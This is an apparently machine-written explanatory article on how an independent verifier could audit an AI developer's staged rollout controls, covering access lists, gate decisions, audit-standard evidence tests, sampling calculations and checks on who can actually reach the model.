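# How a third party could verify staged rollout controls for AI systems

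## What a staged rollout control is and what it produces

In a staged rollout, a developer releases an AI model to successively larger or less closely vetted groups of people, deciding each time whether to move to the next group. A staged rollout control consists of the list of people who may use the model, the settings that enforce the list, the measurements the developer collects while each group uses the model, and the rule for moving to the next group. Auditors use "control" to mean any procedure that a company runs to prevent or detect a particular kind of failure.

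Developers mostly run these controls on themselves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes that regulators should administer access tiers instead, reviews three earlier accounts of model release and observes that all three describe "decisions a developer makes about its own interface". A regulator or customer who wants to rely on such a decision must either take the developer's word for it or turn to a verifier, a person or body independent of the developer that checks the developer's claims. Rollout controls produce a lot of material that looks like proof, such as dashboards, test results and signatures, but this material shows only that the control produced output. The verifier needs separate evidence to establish whether anyone read the output and whether a different result would have stopped the release.

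*Exposure* means who can use the model at a given moment, through which routes, and with which safeguards switched on. It can change even if the number of users stays the same. For example, exposure rises when the same ten thousand people move from a filtered chat application to an unfiltered programming interface (API). A *gate* is the decision point between two stages, with criteria for expanding, holding or withdrawing the release. An *override* is a decision to expand the release although it failed a gate criterion. Overrides can be sensible, since a criterion may turn out to be badly chosen, but recording one as an ordinary pass makes the record false.

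*Withdrawal* takes the model, or one route to it, away from people who already had it. For example, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US* reports that Anthropic suspended its most capable models in June 2026 after the US government ordered it to restrict their use by foreign nationals. Withdrawal works only while the developer controls access to the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI tried to stage the release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. The company offered a hosted version before releasing the weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. The weights leaked 12 days later, and anyone with a copy could then run the model regardless of what the company decided.

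### Gradual software release and AI access tiers

The term "staged rollout" refers to two different practices. The older one comes from software engineering, where it is called canarying. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines this as putting a change live in only part of a service for a limited time, then using the results to decide whether to continue. A router sends a small share of traffic to the new version while the old version serves the rest, and software compares the two. If the new version produces far more errors, the deployment pauses and rolls back, or an engineer investigates.

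Canarying is meant to catch defects that testing misses because a test environment never matches the live service exactly. It also limits the damage they cause. In Google's example, a faulty version that fails 20% of the requests it receives would fail 20% of all requests if released everywhere, but only 1% if released to 5% of traffic. An increase that small is hard to see in the overall error rate, so engineers have to break the figures down by version. According to arc42's *Canary deployment*, reversing a release returns traffic to the old version immediately, but data that the new version has already written may still cause problems.

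In a staged AI rollout, developers choose who gets access rather than what share of traffic does, starting with testers they have vetted and then admitting wider groups. OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026 to a small group of partners that the US government had approved (20, according to a Bloomberg figure repeated by NDTV Profit) and said it expected broader availability within weeks. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024) argues that a gradual release gives the developer more time to find vulnerabilities and reduces the harm they do before they are found. While the model is available only through a hosted API, the developer can also update or shut down every running copy with little disruption.

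Staged rollouts of AI systems are meant to catch misuse, safeguards that fail under deliberate attack, and dangerous capabilities that nobody noticed in the laboratory. These problems take longer to appear than a crash does. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 over nine months in 2019, publishing four increasingly large versions while it and outside partners studied possible harms. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. By contrast, Google's automated canary analysis can assess a software change from as little as five minutes of data.

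Selecting who gets early access also affects how much the first stage reveals about the next. A well-chosen canary receives a representative sample of ordinary traffic, so a clean result is good evidence of what will happen when the rest of the traffic arrives. Vetted testers, however, are by design the people least likely to misuse the model. Unless the developer has asked them to attack it, a first stage without problems is weak evidence about the second.

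The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, lists access tiers as an example of a safety measure. A developer could limit API access to vetted users before "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring". Signatories could choose other measures, but they are committed to proceeding only if they have determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, and otherwise to taking steps such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

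Australia's standard for AI systems in government agencies is closer to the software practice. *Statement 35* requires agencies to use phased roll-out strategies, and suggests splitting traffic between the old and new versions or starting with a subset of users. Agencies must also carry out readiness checks and follow change management practices, which typically include approvals, testing, documentation and a written rationale in the change record for each deployment or update. The standard recommends real-time monitoring during deployment but does not require it.

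Rollback is also recommended rather than required. *Statement 36* recommends a rollout and rollback strategy that limits data corruption, health checks before any traffic reaches the new system, and mechanisms for returning to the last stable version. Critical failures that the agency has defined in advance should trigger rollback automatically, and for all other failures a person analyses what happened and decides what to do. An agency that phased its rollout and recorded its reasons could therefore satisfy every "must" in the two statements without having any way to roll back. Neither statement sets a numerical failure threshold, so the agency chooses its own. The rationale in the change record is probably the most useful item for a verifier, provided that someone wrote it at the time.

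### An invented example

The following case is invented, and its figures describe no real company. A developer releases a new model in four stages: to 200 named testers, then to 10,000 accounts, then to 200,000 accounts, then to everyone. There are three gates, one before each enlargement. To pass a gate, the release must meet three criteria:

- The developer has 95% confidence that serious safeguard failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions.
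- No severe incident is open.
- A designated person has signed an approval.

A session is one continuous conversation or task, and a serious safeguard failure is a session in which the model gives help that its safeguards should have blocked. "95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, the developer would have had at most a 5% chance of seeing results as good as the ones it saw. Stage two's 10,000 accounts produce 30,000 sessions.

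During the rollout, the exposure settings change 400 times. Engineers add and remove accounts, open the API to some users, adjust a filter, or move a group from one safeguard configuration to another. Only three of the decisions behind those changes are gates. Exposure can therefore change a lot between gates without anyone making a decision the company would call an expansion.

### What the control puts out, and for whom

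A *control output* is anything the rollout control produces. Each output is an input to the next. The division of labour below is typical, though companies will differ.

| Output | In the invented example | Who produces it | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access list | The 200 testers' names; later, the admitted accounts | The team that vets or selects users | Engineers who configure access |
| Exposure setting | The configuration of accounts, routes and safeguards, in 400 successive changes | Engineers, or a rollout tool | The serving system, which applies it to each request |
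| Monitoring results | Sessions, serious failures, alerts and open incidents | Monitoring software, and the reviewers who classify sessions | The person or committee deciding at the gate |
| Gate decision | A signed decision to expand, hold or withdraw, including any override | The designated approver | Engineers who change exposure; later, the board or a regulator |
| Withdrawal | An order to remove access, and the setting that does so | The approver, or an automatic rule; engineers carry it out | The serving system, support staff and incident investigators |

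An error near the top of the table affects the rows below it. If the access list wrongly includes 500 unvetted accounts, the exposure setting will admit them, and the monitoring results will describe a different population from the one the approver has in mind.

Software release systems are sometimes built so that one component produces a result and another acts on it. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the shared service that Google uses to judge hundreds of thousands of changes a day. A rollout tool deploys a change to a small population, requests a verdict from the service, and receives PASS, FAIL or NONE. The service only observes and never alters the live system. The rollout tool alone acts on the verdict, by going forward, rolling back or alerting a person.

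People usually make the gate decision for AI models, and some developers' policies specify who. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's scaling policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" were to receive a report on the model's capabilities. If they decided to proceed, they were to share the decision and the report with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before moving forward. A verifier can learn from that policy who should have received what, but needs other evidence to determine whether the recipients read it.

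The decision also needs a documented reason. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes justifying a deployment as documenting and validating the reasoning for going ahead, based on the risk evaluation. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, a signatory's report on its model must justify why the risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how the company reached its decision. For a staged rollout, the conditions matter most because they commit the developer in advance to the circumstances in which it should reconsider.

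### The four claims

A developer that offers its rollout control as a reason for trust is making four claims:

1. The control is in place as described.
2. It produces its output.
3. Someone, or some program, examines the output against a criterion fixed beforehand.
4. The result determines exposure.

Suppose that the developer in the invented example shows a verifier the dashboard for its second gate, and the dashboard reads "pass".

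A verifier cannot tell from the word alone what the dashboard measures. The figures might come from last month's version of the model, exclude API sessions, or use a narrower definition of "serious failure" than the written policy does. To support the first claim, the verifier needs to know which model version, accounts and definition the dashboard is configured to use, and to compare them with the developer's description.

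A control can be configured correctly and still not have run on the 30,000 sessions of stage two. Google includes a third verdict, NONE, because the analysis sometimes cannot reach a conclusion when underlying infrastructure is unavailable. A badly built dashboard might keep showing the last verdict it received, such as "pass", through a week when no analysis ran. To check the second claim, the verifier needs a dated result that can be tied to this stage's data.

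Even a genuine and current result may rest on a criterion that has changed. Google's service learns what is normal for each system. If a check often fails, the service predicts that it will fail again and ignores the failure in the overall verdict. Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge that if a user keeps retrying a release with a harmful anomaly, the service eventually accepts the anomaly as normal and stops flagging it. Accepting this risk to reduce false alarms is defensible for routine software changes, but it would defeat the purpose of a gate for a potentially dangerous model, because the developer could get a "pass" by retrying repeatedly. Evidence for the third claim therefore includes a document that predates the result and states the criterion, along with some trace that the approver compared the result with that criterion. A signature is only weak evidence of that comparison.

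The fourth claim is the hardest to support with a passing result. Exposure widened after the "pass", but it would also have widened if the launch date had been settled months earlier regardless of the result. Google's experience shows that people can ignore results even when the analysis is good. Davidovič and Beyer report incidents in which users disregarded a canary failure and pushed a broken release, and they trace many of these to mistrust of complex automation. Google also warns that noisy metrics can lead operators to ignore or disable the canary process. In such cases, exposure grows even though the control is in place, the output exists and someone has probably seen it. To support the fourth claim, a verifier has to look at occasions when the result was bad, or at the mechanism that would block an expansion without a pass.

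### Design effectiveness and operating effectiveness

Auditors distinguish between how a control is designed and how it operates in practice. *AS 2201*, a standard set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) for auditors of companies listed in the United States, calls these *design effectiveness* and *operating effectiveness*. A control's design is effective if the control would achieve its objective when operated as prescribed by competent people with the necessary authority. Its operation is effective if the control is operating as designed and the person performing it has that authority and competence.

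In the invented example, the gate is badly designed if its approver has no power to delay the launch, however diligently the approver signs. If the approver has that power but signed before the stage-two results came in, the gate's design is sound but it failed in operation.

Design and operation call for partly different tests. For design, the standard lists questioning staff, observing the work and inspecting documents. For operation, it adds *reperformance*, in which the verifier repeats the control's calculation or check from the underlying data instead of reading its result. Questioning staff is never enough on its own. The standard also treats automated controls as generally less risky than those that depend on an individual, as long as the company's general controls over its computer systems are effective. In a rollout, a tool that blocks wider exposure without a "pass" supports both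 the third and fourth claims, unless an engineer can edit the tool unnoticed.

Technology companies encounter the same distinction in SOC 2 reports, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on a service provider's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, by the accounting firm Kahn Litwin, explains that a Type 1 report covers the design of controls as of a specific date, while a Type 2 report covers both their design and their operating effectiveness over a period. Secure Controls Framework's *What is the difference between SOC 2 Type I and Type II?* gives the typical period as six to twelve months.

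A Type 2 report contains a description of the system, management's written assertion that the controls were suitably designed and operated effectively, and the auditor's opinion. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), it also describes the auditor's tests and their results, so that a reader can judge how much checking supports the opinion. In an example from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the auditor samples employees who left during the period and confirms that the company revoked their access and documented it. A verifier could check a sample of testers whose access the developer had withdrawn in much the same way.

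A Type 1 examination of the invented rollout would look at the process for changing exposure as it stood on a single day and assess whether it would stop an unapproved change. A Type 2 examination would draw a sample from the full list of 400 changes and trace each sampled change to an approval. A change without an approval is a *deviation*, an occasion when the control did not operate as described.

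PCAOB accepts that an individual control can count as effective despite some deviations. It is doubtful how far that tolerance should extend to exposure settings, because a count of deviations doesn't reflect their severity. One unapproved change among 400 might add a single tester to a list, or it might open the model to the public. The gates raise a different problem. Testing a control over a period relies on repetition, and three gate decisions are too few to provide it, unlike 400 setting changes. A verifier can and should examine all three decisions, but if all three were passes, they include no case where the gate stopped the rollout from advancing.

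## Inspecting the records of a rollout

A verifier begins with the written procedure that was in force during the rollout, since an approval step in today's version may not have existed at launch. The verifier asks for the document's version history and checks each change to exposure against the version that applied that day. Financial auditors give an opinion on a company's controls as of a single date, so the PCAOB generally lets them leave a replaced control untested if its successor has run long enough to test. A rollout verifier has to cover the old procedure too, because people admitted under it may still have access.

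From the procedure, the verifier lists the records that the rollout should have left, ideally before seeing what the developer has to offer. A folder of tidy approvals looks complete to anyone who doesn't know how many there ought to be. In the invented example, the list would include:

- a vetting decision for each of the 200 named testers
- a request, an approval and a configuration entry for each of the 400 exposure changes
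- the monitoring results, the list of open incidents and the signed approval for each of the three gates
- an exception record for each override
- an order and a configuration entry for each withdrawal

Under guidance from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, when a release goes ahead without the required testing, the exception record must state who approved the exception, the justification, the tests they waived, any compensating measures such as closer monitoring, and a deadline for remediation. An override record with those five items would let a verifier check later whether the extra monitoring took place and whether the developer met the deadline. Under the same guidance, when a change passes every automated check, the test run and its results are the evidence, and nobody needs to sign. A missing signature is therefore a deviation only if the procedure required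 one.

It also helps to follow one change from start to finish before testing many, which auditors call a walkthrough. The PCAOB describes it as tracing a transaction from its origin to the company's records, using the same documents and systems the staff use and questioning them at each important step. For a rollout, the verifier might take one request to admit 50 accounts and follow it through vetting, approval and configuration until the serving system accepts those accounts. One walkthrough won't establish that the other 399 changes went the same way, but it will often reveal a step that the procedure leaves out, such as a second tool through which the sales team can also grant access.

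### Finding every change to exposure

Auditors call the full set of items under test the *population*, which here is every exposure change. The release team's own spreadsheet or ticket queue is the wrong place to start, even though it is the easiest list of these changes to obtain, because it may be incomplete. If the spreadsheet lists only 388 of 400 changes, a random sample from it cannot include the missing 12. Those are probably the changes most likely to lack an approval, since an engineer who skips the approval has little reason to fill in the spreadsheet.

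The configuration history of the serving system is a better source, provided that the software logs every settings change and the release team has no permission to edit the entries. Someone can usually edit a log, so a log that exposes tampering is better evidence than an ordinary log.

One history may not be enough, because several systems can affect exposure. The chat application and the API may each keep their own list of accounts, and the safeguard filters may use a configuration file that belongs to another team. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to compile a full list of model releases from sources including model registries, version control systems and API deployment logs, and to cross-check it against the company's change management system. It also recommends comparing lists of people and systems with permission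 to modify a model against identity management systems, authentication logs and customer subscription records, and reading the script that generated each list. Reading the script takes little effort but is easy to forget. If the script selects only changes to the chat application, its output will omit changes to the API even though every line is accurate.

Exposure can grow without leaving an entry in the records. If a rollout setting gives access to "all paying customers", exposure rises whenever somebody subscribes, even though no engineer has changed the configuration. The verifier has to identify such standing rules and count the accounts they let in, because a review of recorded changes alone would miss this growth.

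The verifier can test whether the history is complete by taking a copy of the exposure settings from the first day of the rollout, applying the 400 recorded changes in order, and comparing the result with the settings on the last day. If the two differ, at least one change is missing from the history or one entry is wrong. The test would miss a change that somebody made on Monday and reversed on Tuesday if neither step was recorded, because the final settings would still match. Comparing the history with copies from several dates, including the day of each gate, can catch some of these changes, but not those made and reversed between two copies.

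PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, requires financial auditors who rely on information produced by the company they are auditing to test the information's *accuracy* and *completeness*, or to test the company's controls over them. An exposure report is accurate if each line matches what happened, and complete if nothing that happened is missing. Auditors must also evaluate whether the information is precise and detailed enough for their purpose. A monthly total of admitted accounts could be accurate and complete but still useless for checking approvals, because nobody can match a total to individual approvals. The standard does not bind someone verifying an AI rollout, but the same reasoning applies.

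Information from outside sources needs a similar check when the developer passes it on. An access log from the developer's cloud provider, or a report from an outside testing firm, could change before it reaches the verifier. For audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, PCAOB (2025) requires auditors to understand where such electronic information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. They must then test whether the company modified it, or test the controls that would prevent this. A verifier can avoid much of this work by getting the log directly from the cloud provider.

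*AS 1105* gives general rules for judging reliability that support that approach. Evidence is more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source independent of the company rather than from inside it, when the auditor obtains it directly rather than indirectly, and when it is an original rather than a copy. An auditor can also ask an outside party for a *confirmation*, a written reply that goes directly to the auditor. In a rollout, the verifier could write to a few of the organisations in stage one and ask what date they first had access. The verifier could then compare the configuration history with replies from people who have no part in maintaining it.

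The PCAOB warns that collecting more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for poor quality. For example, fifty screenshots of the release team's dashboard have the same weakness as one.

### Matching changes with approvals

Once the verifier has the population of changes, it matches them against the approvals in both directions, because each direction finds errors that the other cannot. Tracing from approvals to changes will never reveal a change that nobody approved, since there is no approval to start from. More generally, the PCAOB ties the relevance of a test to whether it is designed to detect overstatement or understatement.

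For each of the 400 entries in the configuration history, the verifier looks for an approval that covers it. The approval and the change should have the same model version, accounts, route and safeguard settings. Comparing only ticket numbers would miss the difference if a manager approved 500 accounts for the filtered chat application and an engineer admitted the same 500 to the unfiltered API.

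Some mismatches have innocent explanations. An engineer may have split one approved change into three entries, or software may have reapplied an old setting after a restart. The verifier should ask for the explanation and then look for evidence to support it, such as a restart in the system log at the minute the setting changed.

There are two reasons to trace approvals to changes as well, although this seems less urgent because an approval to expand access has no effect if nobody carries it out. First, an approval without a matching change may mean that the change took place in a system the verifier hasn't found. The population of changes is then incomplete, and the verifier has to start the first comparison again. Second, the approval may be an order to withdraw access. If the committee ordered the removal of 300 accounts and the configuration history contains no such removal, those accounts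 can still use the model, and a verifier who reads only the signed order could believe they had been removed.

The verifier then checks that each approval came before the change it authorised. A change made at 09:10 and approved at 16:40 the same day is a deviation unless the procedure allowed later approval. The verifier should use the approval time that the ticketing system generated when the approver acted, because anybody can type a date into a document. The approval and change times also need to be in the same time zone, or the offset will produce false deviations or hide real ones.

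A verifier needs each record's editing history as well as its creation time. A manager might approve 500 accounts on Monday, see 5,000 admitted on Tuesday, and change the approved number to 5,000 on Wednesday. The approval's creation time would still be earlier than the admissions. Forty approvals created within three minutes, shortly before the verifier arrives, suggest that somebody was filling gaps in the records.

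Late approval is sometimes right, because nobody should wait for a signature before shutting off a model that is doing harm. The Cloud Security Alliance accepts retroactive approval for true emergencies, and asks auditors to check the justification, whether the change stayed within the scope of the approval, and whether the company closed the exception afterwards. It also asks them to compare the list of exceptions with monitoring alerts, incident logs and customer reports, since a company could leave an embarrassing emergency off the list. In a rollout, it makes sense to treat late approval for widening access more skeptically than late approval for removing it, because it is much less plausible that an emergency required wider access before anyone could approve it.

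When the matching turns up an unapproved change, the verifier has to judge how serious it is. Under PCAOB standards, financial auditors judge the severity of a deficiency by whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to catch an error and by how large the error could be, whether or not one has occurred. By that reasoning, an unapproved change that left 3,000 accounts without safeguards overnight is severe even if nobody used those accounts during that time.

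### Which tests carry the most weight

The PCAOB ranks tests of a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce about whether it works. Inquiry produces the least, followed by observation, inspection of documents, and then reperformance, in which the verifier carries out the control again.

In the invented rollout, inquiry would mean asking the approver how she decides at a gate. Her answer would explain the process as she believes she follows it, or as she would like others to see it. Observation would mean attending the third gate meeting. The PCAOB notes that observation provides evidence only about the moment it takes place, and that people may do a task differently when watched. The approver will probably read the report on a day when a verifier is in the room, whether or not she usually does.

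Inspection means reading the records, which lets the verifier check past gates they did not attend. Most of the work described so far is inspection. It depends on the records being what they appear to be. Reperformance is the strongest method because the verifier no longer relies on the developer's conclusion. A verifier who repeats the developer's monthly comparison of changes and approvals from the raw logs may find mismatches that the developer's staff missed or chose not to report. But if the verifier works from the same incomplete export as the developer, they will get the same wrong answer.

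The ranking holds only "ordinarily", and it can fail for evidence that a control is not working. If an engineer says that the team often widened access first and asked for approval later, the verifier learns more from that than from a hundred tickets that look in order. The PCAOB similarly recognises that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is.

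### What AI control standards accept as evidence

AIUC-1, a standard against which companies can have their AI systems assessed, and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix both cover how deployments are approved. Their evidence differs considerably in scope.

myctrl.tools' *Conduct pre-deployment testing*, a third-party copy of a mandatory AIUC-1 control whose wording may lag behind the official text, lists three core items as typical evidence: test results with severity ratings, a risk assessment with decisions about mitigation, and approval sign-offs with a rationale. A company can supply them as separate documents or in a single file on the deployment gate. The list also has supplemental items, which a company may include. One of these is the configuration of the release software, showing that a deployment cannot proceed until the tests pass.

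For a rollout, the supplemental item, a block on deployment, is arguably stronger evidence than the core items because it bears directly on whether the result determines exposure. A sign-off with a rationale shows only that somebody wrote down a reason. The verifier still has to confirm that the same configuration was active on the day of the rollout.

According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a summary by a compliance consultancy, the company itself documents which changes to its AI system require formal review or approval, names a person accountable for each, and documents the approval with supporting evidence. This gives the verifier a written list to test against, but it also lets the company decide which changes are on it. If the list covers new model versions but omits the opening of the API to existing users, an engineer can open the API without approval and the records will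 contain no deviation. The verifier should therefore compare the list with the kinds of change in the configuration history, and treat an important omission as a flaw in the control's design.

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for the AI Controls Matrix, auditors do more of the tracing themselves. They select releases and confirm that the right teams approved each one, that it went through formal stages from research to alpha, beta and production, and that the company planned for progressive exposure and rollback. For a sample of higher-risk changes, they check that the approved change record, the linked versions, the evaluation results and the update to distribution all agree. For any rollbacks, they compare the trigger with the criteria the company had defined, and check the timeline and who had authority.

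The table sets the main items against the four claims.

| Evidence | Where it appears | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Test results with severity ratings | AIUC-1, core | The control produced its output |
| Risk assessment and sign-off with rationale | AIUC-1, core | Somebody considered the output; weak on whether they used a criterion fixed beforehand |
| Release software configured to require passing tests | AIUC-1, supplemental | The control is in place, and by design a failed test blocks exposure |
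| Release records cross-checked against change records | AI Controls Matrix | The control covered every release, not just the ones on show |
| Distribution update that agrees with the approved change | AI Controls Matrix | Exposure followed the approval |
| Past rollbacks compared with the rollback criteria | AI Controls Matrix | A bad result led the company to reduce exposure |

Neither set helps much with the third claim, that a person or program checked the output against a criterion set in advance. Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to confirm that security metrics guide decisions to promote or roll back a model, but it does so in a single line and doesn't specify what would count as confirmation. An approval can match its change, with the times in the right order, even if the approver never opened the results.

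A fuller record of the decision would help a verifier. In a comment on a report about AI in finance, Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the firm behind AIUC-1, recommended a written conclusion for deployments that a financial institution considers material or high risk. The conclusion would identify the system and the conditions under which it may operate, the evidence considered, the findings and their limitations, the remaining risks, the conditions of approval, the person accountable, and the events that will require a reassessment. If a developer wrote such a document at the first gate, a verifier could check whether any of the listed events occurred before the second gate.

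### How many changes to examine

Checking whether an approval covers the change takes time, so a verifier may want to read only a sample of the 400 approvals. The usual way to calculate the sample size assumes that the verifier hopes to find no deviations in the sample.

Suppose that a share *p* of all changes are deviations. A change drawn at random is then free of deviation with probability 1 − p, and a sample of *n* changes is entirely free of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The verifier wants a clean sample to be unlikely, at most 5%, if the true share is as high as p. That means (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sufficient sample:

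n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 5%, this is −2.996 / −0.0513, or 58.4, so the verifier needs 59 changes. If the verifier finds no deviations among them, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all changes were deviations. Lowering p to 1% raises the sample to 299. The formula assumes a very large population, so 59 is slightly more than the verifier needs for a population of 400 changes, where 55 would be enough to rule out a 5% rate.

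The calculation assumes that the sample is random, that the population is complete, and that the verifier recognises a deviation on seeing one. It also assumes that the sample contains no deviations. If the verifier finds one among the 59, they can only put the rate below about 8%. To tolerate one deviation and still claim a rate below 5%, the verifier has to plan for a sample of 93.

A low rate of deviation is often the wrong thing to establish. Five per cent of 400 is 20 changes, and one of those could have opened the model to the public. If exactly one of the 400 is bad, a sample of 59 leaves out 341 changes, and the chance that the bad one is among them is 341/400, or about 85%. The chance falls as the number of bad changes rises:

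| Bad changes among the 400 | Chance that a sample of 59 contains none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 20 | 4% |

Sampling works well for finding repeated carelessness but can easily miss a single serious lapse. To have a 95% chance of catching one bad change among 400, the verifier would have to read 380 of them, and reading all 400 would be simpler.

The verifier can examine all three gates and settle whether those decisions followed the procedure, but three gates are too few to show how reliable the process is in general, and therefore at the next gate. If the process goes wrong with probability p at each gate, the chance of three clean gates is (1 − p)³. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%. After three clean gates, the verifier can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the process goes wrong less than 63%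 of the time. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 clean gates, or about twenty rollouts of this size. Even the 63% bound treats the three gates as interchangeable, which they are not, because the last gate opens the model to everyone and probably comes under the most commercial pressure.

### Which records to examine in full

The PCAOB lets auditors test everything, specific items, or a sample. It suggests testing everything when a population consists of a few large items, when the risk is significant and other methods would not give enough evidence, or when software can test the whole population. Each of these conditions applies to some part of a rollout.

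The verifier reads all three gate decisions, because they are few and major, along with every override, emergency exception and withdrawal. Software can match entries and compare times, so the verifier runs those checks on all 400 changes. Deciding whether a request and its approval describe the change that took place requires a person to read them, which is slow, so the verifier does this only for a sample of changes.

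The verifier should check the riskier changes more closely. Suppose that 40 of the 400 changes open a new route, loosen a safeguard or admit more than 100 accounts. The verifier reads all 40, plus 59 drawn at random from the other 360. It has to keep the two results separate, because the PCAOB does not allow auditors to project findings from hand-picked items onto the rest of the population. If the 59 are clean, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 18 of the 360 routine changes were deviations. Each of those would have admitted at most 100 accounts.

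An engineer who knows the threshold can stay under it by admitting 5,000 accounts in fifty batches of 100. The verifier should therefore total the accounts admitted each day, by person and by group, and read every batch in any total that looks like a single expansion. Keeping the selection unpredictable also helps, which is why the PCAOB tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year. A rollout verifier can change the threshold between rollouts and draw the random sample only after the developer has handed over the records.

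## Testing who can actually use the model at each stage

Even if all 400 exposure changes have matching approvals, someone without approval could still be using the model. A tester might share a login, or a contractor might reach the model through a system the release team never configured. An access list names only the people the developer means to admit. To find out who is actually using the model, the verifier has to compare the list with usage logs and then send some requests of its own.

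### Listing the routes

A test of one route gives no information about the others, so the verifier starts by listing them all.

| Route | Where the verifier finds evidence of use | What the access list can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own application | Login and session logs | Several people sharing one login |
| API | Request logs, by organisation, project and key | One key carrying requests from thousands of people |
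| Cloud resellers | The cloud provider's logs | Customers whom the provider admitted, or model names that differ from the developer's |
| Contractor environments | The contractor's own logs | People whom the contractor employs or lets in |
| Evaluator accounts | Transcripts of test runs | Access that continues after the evaluation ends |
| Staff | Logs of internal tools | Employees outside the release team, and former employees |

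Members of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted security teams, can also reach some OpenAI models through a reseller, Amazon's Bedrock cloud service. OpenAI lists separate model identifiers for Bedrock, so searching the logs for only the usual identifier would miss those requests.

A verifier also needs to look for indirect routes to the model, including those that the law firm Greenberg Traurig lists for customer companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. These include internal tools and autonomous agents that call a model without anyone logging in to it, aliases (alternative names for the same model), and fallback rules that send a request to a second model when the first is unavailable.

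Evaluators need particular attention because they often work with fewer safeguards than the public gets. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes evaluation runs without the safeguards of the company's released models. Anthropic's first search missed some of these runs, and its staff found them only while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator.

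Counting sessions is a useful way to check that the list of routes is complete. Suppose that in stage two of the invented rollout, the machines running the model logged 31,200 sessions. The 10,000 admitted accounts produced 30,000 of them, staff produced 700 and evaluators 300. The other 200 need an explanation, since they may have come through an unlisted route or from accounts that should not have had access.

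### Matching use against permission

For each session, the verifier checks whether the access list in force at that minute permitted the account to use the model through that route with those safeguards. If the verifier used the final version of the list, it would miss an account that used the model on Monday but was only added to the list on Tuesday. Software can check all 31,200 sessions, so the verifier doesn't need to sample.

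Suppose 8,640 accounts used the model during stage two, and 8,590 of them were on the list. Of the other 50, staff held 31 and evaluators held 12, and the verifier checks those against separate lists. The remaining seven accounts produced the 200 unexplained sessions. The developer had withdrawn access from four of them, and nobody can explain the other three. Even three accounts out of 8,640 matter, because each got past the settings that enforce the list, and other people could do the same.

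This comparison doesn't identify the people using each account. A company with a single API key may be passing on requests from thousands of its own customers, whom the developer never sees. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members to resell access or extend it to outside users, but a contractual ban doesn't show whether members comply. To check, the verifier can ask the customer for its list of users or look for a key being used from many unrelated networks at once.

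OpenAI also requires individual Daybreak members to log in with a physical security key, which holds a credential that can't be copied to another device. This makes accounts harder to share, although a member could still lend someone the key.

### Trying accounts that the system should refuse

Logs cover only the attempts that people have made. If nobody outside the list has tried to get in yet, the match will be clean whether or not the block works. The verifier therefore tries to use the model from accounts that the system should turn away:

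- an ordinary account that the developer never admitted
- an account whose access the developer has withdrawn
- an account admitted to the chat application, used through the API
- an admitted account that asks for the safeguard settings of a more trusted tier

At the same time, the verifier sends a request from an account that the system should accept. Without that comparison, an outage would look like a successful refusal. Ideally, the release team doesn't know which accounts are the verifier's, since an engineer could block only those accounts. But someone senior at the developer has to know, so that nobody mistakes the test for an attack.

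OpenAI tells customers to check access with a direct request, because some Daybreak models work for approved customers even though they are missing from the list of available models. A verifier who checked only the list could wrongly conclude that an account had no access to a model.

Getting an answer also doesn't prove that a tester reached the intended model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when Fable 5's safeguards block a request, the company sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. The verifier should therefore match each test request with its entry in the serving log, which ought to identify the model that answered.

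OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* warns that a refused request does not by itself confirm that access is missing, because an out-of-date credential, a wrong model name or a limit on content can also cause a refusal. The simplest precaution is to ask a harmless question, such as what the capital of France is. A safeguard should not block that question, so if the system refuses it with a permissions error, the access control probably blocked it.

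### Withdrawn access and promised safeguards

To measure how quickly a withdrawal works, the verifier compares the time of the order with the time of the last request that each route served afterwards. Suppose the developer orders a withdrawal at 14:00. The application stops serving the account at 14:06 and the API stops at 14:15, but a cloud reseller continues until 09:30 the next morning. The withdrawal took nineteen and a half hours, even if the developer's dashboard showed it as complete within minutes.

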